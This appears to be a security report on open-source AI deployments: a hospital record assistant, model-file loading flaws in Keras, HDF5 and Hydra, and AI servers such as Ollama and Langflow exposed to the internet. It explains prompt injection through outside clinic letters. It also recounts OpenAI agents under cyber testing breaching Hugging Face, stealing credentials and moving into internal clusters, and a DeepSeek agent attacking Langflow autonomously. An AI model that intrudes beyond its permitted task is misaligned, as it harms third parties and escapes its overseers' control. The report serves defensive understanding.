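# Security of open-source AI in hospital records, cloud services and national security systems

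## What an open-source AI application consists of and who runs one

An open-source AI application is a working system built mainly from openly licensed code. It usually includes an open-weight model, which is a trained model whose numerical parameters (its weights) anyone may download and run. Hospitals use such applications to search and summarise patient records. Cloud companies rent out the machines that run them. According to Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026), the Pentagon wants AI that it controls and can operate without large data centres that an enemy could target.

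An open-source AI application consists mostly of the kinds of software that hospitals and armies used long before language models existed, such as databases, web servers and programs that open PDF files. The trained model is one set of files within it. The conventional software has the usual flaws, and the model adds its own, mainly because it may treat any text it receives as an instruction. An operator who wants to process patient files or military data with the application needs evidence about many parts from many makers, most of whom it has never dealt with.

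### A record assistant, part by part

Suppose a doctor with a patient's file open asks a program, which we will call the record assistant, whether the patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin, and gets a short answer with links to the source documents. The example is invented, but 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with a similar assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, between May and October 2025. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, describes in some detail how that assistant was built.

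| Part | Kind | Receives | Passes on | At Saint-Luc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code and chat page | Ordinary software | The doctor's question; whatever the other parts return | A prompt to the inference server; an answer to the doctor | A cut-down version of OpenWebUI |
| Connector to the record system | Ordinary software | A request for one patient's data | Allergies, medicines, notes | FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data |
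| Document store | Ordinary search software, sometimes with a small AI model that turns text into numbers | A search query | Matching documents | Apache Solr; Microsoft's Azure Search |
| Inference server | Ordinary software with an AI purpose | Prompts from the network; weights from disk | Generated text | vLLM |
| Weights | The AI model itself | The prompt, as numbers | Scores for the next piece of text | Qwen3-235B |
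| Libraries | Mostly ordinary software | Files and messages | Converted text and data | Docling, which converts PDFs |

The application connects to two closed products, the commercial record system Epic and Microsoft's Azure Search.

When the doctor launches the assistant, Epic issues an access token, a temporary digital pass that limits what the application can fetch based on the doctor's role, the selected patient and the application's permissions. The application collects the patient's age, allergies, conditions, medicines and immunisations, then adds up to 20 signed documents from the hospital's files, stopping at 50,000 characters. It can also add the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from a regional network through which Brussels care providers share documents. All of this and the doctor's question go into one long text, which the inference server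 runs through the model. If the model produces a search request instead of an answer, the application searches an index of medical literature, has the model pick three of the resulting documents, and runs the model again with those documents added.

A trust boundary is the point where data from a party with less authority reaches a program with more. The doctor's login is an obvious one, and the prompt is a less obvious one. The prompt combines the doctor's question and a letter from an outside clinic into a single stream of text. The model's weights don't reliably separate the two, so a sentence in the letter can steer the model as though the operator had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The access token doesn't prevent it, because the doctor is authorized to open the letter.

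Another boundary lies in front of the inference server, which accepts requests from anything that can reach it over the network. vLLM's *Security* page states that traffic between machines in a multi-machine installation is insecure by default, that the built-in key check covers only part of the server, and that the server loads its cached files without verifying them, including formats that can run code. It leaves the operator to isolate the network, put a filtering proxy in front of the server and keep the cache private. Saint-Luc uses a gateway program, LiteLLM, to control access to its vLLM servers and cap usage.

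The weights and libraries cross a boundary when someone copies them from a public site onto a hospital machine, and again at every update. From then on they run with the hospital's authority. The model's output crosses in the other direction, into a program that can run searches and open links. Saint-Luc's application opens only addresses on a list its developers drew up beforehand.

The application runs on machines that the hospital owns or rents. If the hospital owns them, its network is the outer layer of protection. If it rents them, the cloud provider's software runs beneath the application, and other customers (tenants) may share the hardware. Saint-Luc bought a $400,000 server, though Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller set-up costs under $50,000. They report that no patient data leaves the hospital's infrastructure. But the index of internal hospital procedures is in a private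 instance on Microsoft's cloud, so the claim holds only if doctors' queries to that index contain no patient data or if the instance counts as part of the hospital's infrastructure.

### Kinds of harm, and how people score them

Security practitioners group harms into three types. Confidentiality fails when someone reads a patient's notes without authorization. Integrity fails when someone alters the medication list, the model's weights or the summary the doctor receives. Availability fails when the assistant stops answering, which matters at Saint-Luc because emergency physicians use it to prepare consultations. Any of these failures can happen without an attacker. One summary at Saint-Luc left out pathology results because the connector had not indexed them correctly.

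A disclosed software flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under a scheme called CVSS. *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a recent flaw in vLLM that let callers use the server without the configured key in versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. The flaw scores 9.1, or "critical", but the score doesn't account for how a hospital deploys the server. The danger is smaller than 9.1 suggests if only one gateway machine can reach the server, but the operator should worry much more if it faces the internet.

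A single score also doesn't show which kind of harm it measures. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, has a title that begins "Data exposure" and a score of 7.5. But the code used to calculate that score rates the effect on availability as high and the effects on confidentiality and integrity as none. Either the title or the scoring is misleading, and an operator who sorted flaws by score alone would not notice.

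### Code, weights and training data

"Open" covers an AI system's code, parameters and training data, which outsiders can inspect to very different degrees. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a separate requirement for each in its Open Source AI Definition. A developer must publish the complete code for training and running the system, the parameters, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system.

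Source code is text that people wrote, and other people can read it, find the line that checks a password and see whether the check is sound. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, published alongside the definition, takes the Linux kernel as the standard case, in which anyone can rebuild the running program from the source. Weights are a very long list of numbers produced by training. An outsider can load them, run them on test questions, measure them and train them further, but can't read them to find out what the model has learned to do. No line in the file corresponds to "ignore the allergy list when this phrase appears", even if the model has learned to behave that way. The developers themselves have trouble repeating a training run reliably.

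Training data could help explain such behaviour, but developers seldom release it. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the models that appear most often in this report's account of hospitals, come with weights under permissive licences but without training data. The Open Source Initiative, comparing open-source and open-weight AI, notes that open-weight releases also leave out training code. Volunteers who tested the Initiative's definition of open-source AI on older models passed Pythia, OLMo and T5, among others, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral for missing components or unsuitable terms.

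Some critics consider even this definition too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed, and that a definition which lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people don't program these models in the ordinary sense, and that a strict rule would rule out open-source AI in medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data. For such data, it asks for a description detailed enough that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

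Schneier has the stronger argument on security, at least on the narrow point, because a description of a dataset won't reveal a few hundred documents that somebody planted in it. But releasing the full dataset would settle less than his analogy implies, since nobody can read billions of documents, and a hospital that had them still couldn't work out what the finished model will do. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, took a similar position in 2024. Its *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* says that people who use a model without access to its training data have only a limited ability to find or fix its vulnerabilities, and that the developers therefore owe them more care.

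### Where the parts sit in the three sectors

OpenMRS is an open-source medical record system that clinics with few resources often use. It is a database with screens and forms, and its developers plan to attach an AI model to it. OpenMRS's *Chart Search (aka ChartSearchAI)* describes clinicians who see hundreds of patients a day, with 90 seconds for each, and proposes a search bar that answers questions such as when a patient last had a tetanus shot. The question would pass from the browser to a module on the record server, and from there to a language model that the clinic hosts itself, because the plan forbids sending patient data to an outside service such as ChatGPT. OpenMRS's *2026-01-29 AI Meeting Notes* (2026) record a six-month timeline for the work, ending in June 2026, and a question about whether that date is realistic.

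OpenEMR, like OpenMRS, is an open-source record system, not an AI model. The release notes for version 8.2.0 (OpenEMR, 2026) list features such as a view-only mode for appointments and an audit layer for database queries. OpenEMR gets AI features through add-ons. One add-on, which its developers present in the forum post *Audio2Note Module*, drafts notes and summarises a patient's three latest notes, using small models on what they describe as self-hosted software.

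The typical component in the cloud sector is the inference server. One such server, vLLM, comes without a model and loads whichever one the operator supplies. It also accepts requests in the format of SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models, so the same program can run on a hospital's own machines or in a rented data centre. Operators have many models to choose from. Defense One reports that Microsoft's chief executive puts the company's cloud catalogue at over 11,000.

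A simpler example from scientific and defence work is HDF5, a file format for large sets of numbers with an open-source library that reads and writes it. HDF5 is not itself AI, but Keras, a machine-learning library, can save a model's weights in it. The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, claims in *Strengthening Safety, Security, and Privacy in the HDF5 Ecosystem* that thousands of organisations use it, in fields from scientific research to national security. This is a general claim that does not identify any particular defence system.

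### What openness does to assurance

Assurance is the evidence and argument an operator relies on when it says a system is secure enough for a stated use. Openness makes some of that evidence easier to get, because outsiders can examine the code and publish what they find. CISA's staff expect the same kind of public study to help with models whose developers disclose their data. Patient records can also stay on the hospital's own machines, and the operator depends less on any one vendor. A downloaded model stays the same until the operator changes it, whereas the vendor of a hosted model can replace it overnight. Saint-Luc tests each new model on medical exam questions and on its own tasks, then has a group of physicians try it in practice before general release. Those results remain valid until the hospital changes something.

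The same permanence is a drawback when a model turns out to be defective. Its developer can publish a corrected version but can't update or recall the copies already in use. The 2026 dispute over open-weight models was partly about whether this is acceptable. Nvidia and Microsoft publicly backed such models, while Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory safety testing of all models. A free download also comes without a supplier contractually bound to answer the hospital's questions or deliver a repair by a given date. Volunteers write much of the code, and the NSF, the US science-funding agency, says that such projects often lack the resources for security work. It now pays for that work on both OpenMRS and HDF5.

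So the duty falls on whoever deploys the system. Saint-Luc took on much of it by completing a data-protection assessment, declaring the assistant to the Belgian medicines agency as a medical device made in-house, and recording which model version gave each answer. Supervision still weakened after the hospital-wide launch, when users rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies. Griot and colleagues doubt that voluntary feedback is enough for monitoring.

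Other deployments are documented in much less detail. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), a review of public announcements by China's top 100 hospitals, found 58 deployments of DeepSeek models in 48 of them, at least 37 on private installations. The first dates from 10 February 2025, less than four weeks after the model's release. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before deployment, and 32 omitted the model version in use. Announcements are partly publicity, and hospitals may well have done more testing than they reported, but none of the 58 explained how the testing was done, so outsiders cannot check it.

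## Model and data files that can act when opened

Before the record assistant can answer questions, its inference server has to turn a file on disk into a working model in memory. Programmers call this deserialization, which means rebuilding a program's objects from a stored file. In outline, a neural network's loader reads a description of the network's structure (how many layers, of what type and size) and creates an object for each layer. For each block of weights, it then looks up the size, reserves memory, finds the numbers in the file and copies them in.

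Whoever writes a model or data file chooses which objects the loader creates, how much memory it reserves and where it looks for the numbers. The loader carries out those choices with all the permissions of the person or service that started it. This is fine if the hospital made the file, but if a stranger made it, safety depends on which of those choices the loader blocks.

### Stored objects and stored numbers

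The least restrictive format is pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, pickle saves an object by writing a small program that reconstructs it, and Python runs that program when someone loads the file. Whoever creates the file can add other code to the program, which then runs during loading, before anyone has put a question to the model. The file can still contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

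Formats other than pickle also have this property. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 saving methods documented by five widely used machine-learning libraries. Six of them allow a file's author to run arbitrary code by design. One of the six, TensorFlow's SavedModel, stores the model as a graph of operations instead of using pickle. Earlier researchers had shown that some TensorFlow operations can read files or use the network.

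PyTorch, another of the five, now loads only weights unless the user chooses otherwise. Its loader still reads a pickle file but rebuilds only arrays and a few basic types. Because the file no longer holds the whole model, the user has to get the code that defines the network separately, perhaps by downloading it from the same unknown source. No loader setting restricts what that code does.

The safetensors format comes from Hugging Face, whose public site hosts over 2.1 million models. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and one block of text for labels and settings. It contains no program for the loader to run, so opening one can't run code the way opening a pickle file can. But the loader still needs the network's structure, which many libraries read from a settings file that comes with the weights.

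Unit 42 found three open-source AI libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, that could execute code placed in those settings. All three passed the settings to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra has a function that creates an object from a name and a set of arguments. The libraries' developers expected this function to receive the names of their own components, but it accepts the name of any Python function, including those that execute text as code. Two of the libraries, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok, were vulnerable even though they load weights only from safetensors files.

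NVIDIA's NeMo library had apparently contained the flaw since at least 2020, and in January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format. All three developers have since repaired their code, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used the flaws. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that detects such files, but NVIDIA and Salesforce each registered a CVE rated "high", which confirms that the flaws were real.

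The repairs differ in quality. NVIDIA's developers compare each name with a list of approved prefixes, then look up what the name refers to and check that too, because a name with an approved prefix can refer to a dangerous function outside the approved library. Hydra's developers instead wrote a list of forbidden names, which Unit 42 found trivial to bypass. Hydra's documentation warns that the list is incomplete.

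Digregorio and colleagues also looked for flaws in methods that promise security and still store a complete model. They found six previously unreported flaws, each of which let a crafted file run code, and they rightly conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. But an operator who insists on numbers-only files still removes the easiest attack, because the six flaws are in methods that rebuild whole models, and those Unit 42 found are in libraries wrapped around safetensors, not in the format itself. Their survey of practitioners is perhaps more worrying, because it found that reassuring names and documentation lead people to trust settings more than they should.

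### Four flaws in Keras

The Keras library saves a complete model as a .keras file, an archive that contains a text description of the network and a separate file of weights in HDF5, the general scientific data format from the previous section. Older versions of Keras put everything into a single HDF5 file with the ending .h5, and Keras 3 still opens these. The network description is mostly harmless text, but developers can write a "Lambda" layer containing their own Python code, and that code goes into the saved file. A setting called safe_mode, on by default, makes the loader refuse such layers.

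Keras's safe_mode setting did nothing for .h5 files, a flaw made public in September 2025 (CVE-2025-9905). Loading one with safe_mode=True produced no warning or error, and any Python inside it ran with the user's permissions. In a report reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the finder concedes that the behaviour was in some sense intentional, since the documentation limits the setting to the newer format. The finder also asked several colleagues, all security specialists, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The sample was tiny and informal, but hospital staff are unlikely to understand the setting better.

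The severity score an operator sees for this flaw depends on the record. The entry with the finder's report lists 8.7 under CVSS version 4, while OSV's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) lists 7.3 under version 3.1.

Safe mode covers the step in which the loader rebuilds objects, but the next flaw, CVE-2026-1669, was in the step that reads the weights. HDF5 has a feature called external storage, which lets a file store only the path to another file that holds an array's numbers. Keras followed these paths while loading weights, so a crafted model could contain the path of a private key on the user's machine, and Keras would load the key as if it were part of the model.

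This attack steals data without running code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2546* (2026) explains that the stolen bytes become model parameters, which can appear in the model's output or remain in the model when the user saves and shares it. The attacker benefits only if they can get that output or copy, which is quite likely on a public service that runs other people's models and less likely on a closed hospital network. The flaw has a score of 7.1.

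Keras's developers then added a check for external storage but missed virtual datasets, a related feature that can assemble one array from pieces of other HDF5 files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026) records that versions up to and including 3.13.2, one of the two releases meant to fix the vulnerability, could still be made to read files this way. The remaining vulnerability is narrower because the target must itself be an HDF5 file, and its severity score is 5.5. But a research hospital may well keep scans or sensor recordings in such files.

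Anyone relying on a single record could easily have missed that the fix was incomplete. OSV published its entry on the external-storage flaw on 13 July 2026, 12 days after INCIBE's record of the incomplete fix, and still lists 3.13.2 as a repaired version. That is correct for the flaw the entry describes, but an operator who updated to 3.13.2 and took no further action would have remained exposed. INCIBE's record also leaves version 3.14.0 out of the affected range, although the fix came in 3.14.1, so it is safer to assume that 3.14.0 is vulnerable.

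Another Keras flaw, CVE-2026-0897, concerns the step that reserves memory. Corgea's *Keras vulnerable to DoS via Malicious .keras Model*, a security company's copy of the original advisory, describes a file whose weights supposedly form an array of 50,000,000 rows by 50,000,000 columns. The arithmetic is short:

- 50,000,000 × 50,000,000 = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers
- 2.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers × 4 bytes each = 10¹⁶ bytes
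- 10¹⁶ ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 8.88 pebibytes

The file takes up 100 to 400 kilobytes (the same advisory elsewhere gives 31) because its author filled in almost none of the array and HDF5 compresses the rest. Keras would request 10,000 times the memory of a one-terabyte server, or 25 billion to 100 billion times the size of the file. No machine can provide that much, so at best the program stops with an error message. When the person who found the flaw tried it on Google Colab, a service that rents out machines for short computing jobs, loading the model repeatedly used up all the memory and killed the session. At a hospital, this would make the software unavailable. A loader can prevent it by checking the stated size against a limit before reserving memory.

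| Flaw | What can happen on loading | Affected Keras versions | First repaired versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9905 | Python code in an .h5 file runs despite safe_mode=True | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-1669 | Keras reads a local file through external storage | 3.0.0 to 3.12.0; 3.13.0 and 3.13.1 | 3.12.1; 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12480 | Keras reads a local HDF5 file through a virtual dataset | Up to 3.13.2 | 3.12.2; 3.14.1 |
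| CVE-2026-0897 | Keras requests far more memory than exists | 3.0.0 to 3.12.0; 3.13.0 and 3.13.1 | 3.12.1; 3.13.2 |

Keras relies on the HDF5 library, which has flaws of its own. It is written in C, a language that doesn't stop a program from writing past the memory it has reserved. Heber and Pourmal (2026) found in *HDF5 Audit Report* that past versions repeatedly used sizes and positions from a file without checking them. The official tool for looking inside HDF5 files, h5dump, had a memory error in version 1.14.1-2 and earlier that a malicious file could use to crash it. Nobody has established whether an attacker could also use the error to run code. Inspecting a suspicious file with h5dump therefore carries a small risk, so security teams should do it on an isolated machine.

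### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an attack using the external-storage feature did damage on Hugging Face's live service. The company hosts datasets as well as models, and a background service opens the files that users upload and returns their contents as rows of data. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills carried out the attack, Fortune (2026) reported after OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement.

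Heber and Pourmal use Hugging Face's technical timeline to reconstruct how the agents read files on its machine. The agents uploaded valid HDF5 files whose external storage paths pointed to files on that machine. The service opened those paths with its own permissions. It read its source code and the settings that Linux keeps for each running program, which included credentials, and returned the bytes as dataset rows.

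The intruder ran code through a separate flaw, a template injection, rather than through HDF5. The service treated text in a dataset's configuration as a template and executed instructions inside it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

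The first disclosure lists two routes into the service, both ways to run code, and doesn't mention HDF5. A later, much fuller account includes the HDF5 read. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes from that account's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Other companies that read only the first disclosure had no reason to examine their own HDF5 readers.

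Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

### Whose permissions the file borrows

Security researchers call what happened to the dataset service a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate access to something sensitive uses that access on behalf of someone who has none. The agents had no right to read files on Hugging Face's machine. But the HDF5 library runs with the permissions of whichever program loads it, so the service used its own permissions on a file path that an outsider had chosen.

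Heber and Pourmal therefore place the fault in the authority the service held, not in the HDF5 reader. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* rebuts a speaker at the Black Hat security conference who had described the incident as a vulnerability in HDF5. External storage has been a documented feature since the first release in November 1998, the uploaded files were valid, and the library did what its manual describes. Most importantly, an operator who read "HDF5 vulnerability" and only updated the library would not have fixed the problem. Hugging Face fixed it by changing its own software.

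The HDF Group is defending its own product here, and Heber, who co-wrote the audit, is its executive director. The facts support them on the narrow question, but less so on the wider question of whether a library should open any path that a file contains unless the application blocks it. The maintainers of h5py, the Python interface to HDF5, considered checking every dataset for external storage and judged it possible but laborious. They recommended isolating untrusted files instead and asked the HDF5 developers for a single control covering all the features that reach outside a file. Keras's developers tried to write their own check and overlooked virtual datasets. If each application has to find all these features on its own, some will miss one.

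In his first account of the incident, Heber (2026) says the feature worked as designed but concedes that this "does not resolve the issue". He proposes a mode for untrusted files in which HDF5 refuses outside references by default. The audit treats this mode as not yet built. Until it is, each service is responsible for rejecting external storage unless it needs it, and for giving the file reader access to as few other files as possible and no credentials. The HDF Group wants the same policy for virtual datasets, links to other files, and plug-ins (extra code that HDF5 loads to handle unusual data).

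Plug-ins need particular care because they are code. TensorFlow 2.17.0 searched for HDF5 plug-ins in an insecure location, so a local user with few permissions could put one there and have it run with another user's permissions. Because the attacker already needed an account on the machine, this is a bigger problem on a shared research server than on a dedicated one.

The record assistant's document converter is in much the same position as Hugging Face's dataset service, because it runs on hospital equipment and opens letters written by outside clinics. There is no suggestion that Saint-Luc's converter has this kind of flaw. But if a converter can read the assistant's passwords and settings, any flaw in it may expose them. Confining it to one document at a time would leave little else to expose.

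### Scanning files before anyone loads them

Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, runs an antivirus program on every upload and searches for credentials that users have included by accident, according to Digregorio and colleagues. For pickle files, it also lists the suspicious Python modules that the file would import, and it uses scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle, another such site, doesn't publicly document any scanning of the models its users contribute. PyTorch Hub fetches models and their setup code straight from the developers' repositories.

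A scanner can find only what its makers thought to look for. Listing modules works for pickle files, but Unit 42 reported in January 2026 that Hugging Face didn't flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe, and that users couldn't easily see the settings text used to exploit the Hydra flaws. Like Hydra's list of forbidden names, any scanner that matches names will miss a dangerous function reached under another name. A clean result therefore shows a hospital that a file lacks certain known warning signs, which is useful but doesn't establish that the file is safe.

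A scan can also become outdated before the file is loaded. The finder of the external-storage flaw recommended searching weight files for outside references before Keras opens them. Heber and Pourmal point out that this check is no longer reliable if someone replaces the file, or changes what a path leads to, between the scan and the loading. They want the loader to tie the scan result to the exact file it opens and to check again when it follows a reference. A hospital can partly achieve this by scanning a file once, recording its digital fingerprint and allowing the inference server to load only a file that matches. Signatures, which a later section covers, add evidence of who made the file. Neither fingerprints nor signatures reveal a flaw that the scanner missed, so the loader still needs to run with few permissions.

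### What names, labels and logs reveal

A data file can also reveal information its owner meant to keep private, without any flaw or attack. In an HDF5 file, the author can give each array a name, a comment and any number of labels, called attributes. Scientists value this because a colleague who opens the file years later can tell what the numbers mean. Heber and Pourmal are concerned about people who protect the numbers but forget the information stored with them.

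Suppose a hospital encrypts the scans in an HDF5 file and sends the file to a research partner that may handle the encrypted data but not learn whose it is. HDF5 has no built-in encryption, so the hospital uses an add-on that encrypts the numbers as they are stored. Custom add-ons can also encrypt some object names, but not the attributes or the layout. If an attribute contains the patient's name and date of birth, the partner can read both, even without HDF5 software, by using standard tools that extract readable text from any file. In the United States, both these details and the scan are protected health information under the health privacy law HIPAA. Even without labels, the way the file groups and stores its arrays can suggest what kind of examination produced them.

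Logs spread the same information further. The official HDF5 tools display a file's contents, and people routinely save their output, feed it into automated logs or attach it to bug reports. A technician who runs one to check that a file is intact may leave a copy of its labels where far more people can read them. Temporary files and caches also spread this information, and often remain after the job that created them ends.

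Heber and Pourmal recommend deciding what each recipient needs and removing the rest before sharing. They insist on searching the raw bytes afterwards, since a label that no longer appears in the tool's listing may still be recoverable from the file. Their finding is provisional because it is based on how the format works, and they did not measure how many files carry sensitive labels or how often people share them. A hospital can check its own files without waiting for those figures. If it can't remove the labels, it can hide them by encrypting the entire file, but then nobody can read one scan without decrypting all of them, and the data is lost if the key is lost.

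## AI servers and workflow tools reachable from the internet

Once the record assistant's inference server has loaded the model's weights, it listens for requests. Another program connects over the network, sends a prompt with settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and gets text back. The server can't open the record system, but it handles confidential data because each prompt contains a patient's history. It can also use the hospital's expensive graphics processors and read any files that the account it runs under can access.

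Workflow builders usually have access to much more. Langflow, an open-source example, lets people assemble an AI application on screen by connecting boxes. One box might hold a prompt, another a database search, and another Python code the user typed in. The server stores the finished arrangement, called a flow, and runs it on request, so the owner typically gives the server database passwords, keys for paid models and credentials for a cloud account. Langflow is ordinary web software that connects models to other systems. It contains no AI model itself, and one of its features is running code that users supply.

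If an inference server reachable from the internet has no login, anyone can use its computing power at the owner's expense. A workflow builder with no login lets anyone use every account connected to it, and often run code on the machine.

AI servers and workflow tools often don't require a login by default. Ollama, an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware, initially accepts connections only from the machine it is installed on. The owner can open it to the network by changing one setting, perhaps to use the model from a second computer, and if no firewall blocks outside connections, anyone on the internet can then use it too. Langflow has automatic login switched on by default, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours*.

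### How many servers are open

The largest count, 175,108 distinct Ollama hosts in 130 countries, comes from SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which sells data about machines on the internet. SentinelLABS published it in *Silent Brothers*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January.

That total includes every host that answered at any point in 293 days of scanning. The scans found 36% of them, about 63,000, only once. Another 13%, about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and account for 76% of all observations. Home internet addresses also change, so one computer may appear as several hosts. The 23,000 is therefore a better estimate of how many servers stay open, and an attacker would find those servers most useful.

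More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool-calling, which means that the model can request an action such as reading a file or running code. SentinelLABS rates tool-calling without a login as the most severe risk it found. The percentage probably overstates the danger, because a separate program has to carry out an Ollama model's requests, and the scans did not show whether anyone had connected any tools. SentinelLABS's concern about assistants that search private documents is better supported. If one of these has no login, a stranger can ask it which passwords the documents mention.

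Intruder, which sells vulnerability scanning, described its own survey in a contributed article for The Hacker News in May 2026. It used certificate transparency logs, which are public registers of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections, to gather about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. It then sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a connected model, and 31%, roughly 1,600, answered. This is far fewer than SentinelLABS found, partly because a home computer running Ollama seldom has a certificate, but it is better evidence of access because the models replied.

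One of those models responded as a health and wellbeing assistant, and another as a helper connected to cloud management systems. Intruder's team stopped there for ethical reasons, so it did not learn what the second one could have changed. The team also found more than 90 open chatbots and agent platforms, some of them in government and finance, whose workflows an outsider could have rewritten. One ran on Flowise, another workflow builder, and displayed a list of its stored credentials. Flowise hid the passwords, but a visitor could still have used the tools that relied on them, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

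The most recent of the three counts is from Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported in September that the company's researchers had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a check that the web server makes before it returns anything. The other 98% weren't necessarily open to everyone, because a program without this gate might still turn strangers away with its own login page.

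All four companies behind these counts sell products or data for security or privacy, which affects how they describe their findings. Intruder, for example, calls AI infrastructure "more vulnerable, exposed, and misconfigured than any other software we've ever investigated" but gives no figures for the other software. This commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and other researchers can repeat such scans. The three counts don't form a trend, because they cover different programs and use different methods.

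Exposure also doesn't prove a breach, because a scan records only that a machine answered. The machine may be a hobbyist's spare computer with nothing private on it, a service its owner opened on purpose, or a decoy that security researchers set up to attract attackers. A breach requires someone to use the access to read, change or disable something, and none of the three surveys measured how often that happened. The surveys do support a narrower claim that should still concern hospitals, which is that thousands of owners left a server open and many of them probably don't know it.

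### The Langflow flaw of March 2026

Langflow lets the owner of a flow publish it, for instance as a chatbot, so that visitors can use it without an account. The server should run the version stored in its database, but NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an optional field that let visitors send their own flow for the server to run instead. Since a flow can contain Python code, any visitor could run code on the server, and Langflow did nothing to confine that code.

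GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.8 and classifies it as missing authentication and code injection, two weaknesses far older than language models. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) covers an earlier flaw that let strangers run code through the part of Langflow that checks users' code. The developers fixed it by requiring a login. The same fix would have defeated the purpose of public flows, which visitors are supposed to use without logging in.

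| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Langflow's maintainers publish the advisory |
| 18 March | Attackers reach decoy servers 20 hours later, and one steals credentials within 25 hours |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and gives federal agencies until 8 April to act |
| 26 March | Researchers report that version 1.8.2, supposedly repaired, is still vulnerable |
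| 14 April | The maintainers release version 1.9.0, which contains the repair |

The attack times come from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Sysdig, which sells software that detects attacks in progress, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys within hours of the advisory. Nobody had published attack code yet, so the attackers apparently built theirs from the advisory's description. Six internet addresses attacked in the first 48 hours. Four sent identical code and probably belonged to one operator, and the other two shared a server for stolen data, so there may have been as few as two attackers. One attacker copied the settings where Langflow installations usually keep passwords and keys.

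Decoys can show how quickly attackers move and what they look for, but not how many real organisations they stole from. Sysdig's figure of 20 hours is an upper limit on the delay before the first attack, since someone may have attacked a real server before reaching a decoy.

Langflow's release notes for version 1.8.2 announced a fix for CVE-2026-33017, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix in the code, so they tried a published attack on 1.8.2, and it worked. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for managing packages, but the maintainers confirmed their result. The maintainers' own advisory had named 1.9.0 as the fixed version all along, but that version did not yet exist.

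Version 1.9.0 came out four weeks after the advisory, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), and six days after the federal deadline. Until then, agencies could only shield the server, stop using it or install an unfinished build. Unfinished builds could still be vulnerable. BeyondMachines recommended the eighth development build of 1.9.0 or later, but NVD lists development builds up to the eleventh as vulnerable. Engelberg and Ouzan found that the eighteenth resisted the attack. In mid-May, a month after the release, GitLab's entry still listed no solution.

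Sysdig argues that detecting attacks in progress has to become the main defence when attackers move this fast. Sysdig sells such detection, but the argument has some force because there was no finished fix for four weeks. Sysdig also recommends a cheaper measure, keeping Langflow off the open internet or putting a proxy with a login in front of it. There is a little evidence that such restrictions work. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used the model DeepSeek as an autonomous agent. When the agent tried this Langflow flaw, the target's restrictive configuration stopped it. The agent then looked for flaws in other products, including the workflow tool n8n, so the restriction protected Langflow but not necessarily everything around it.

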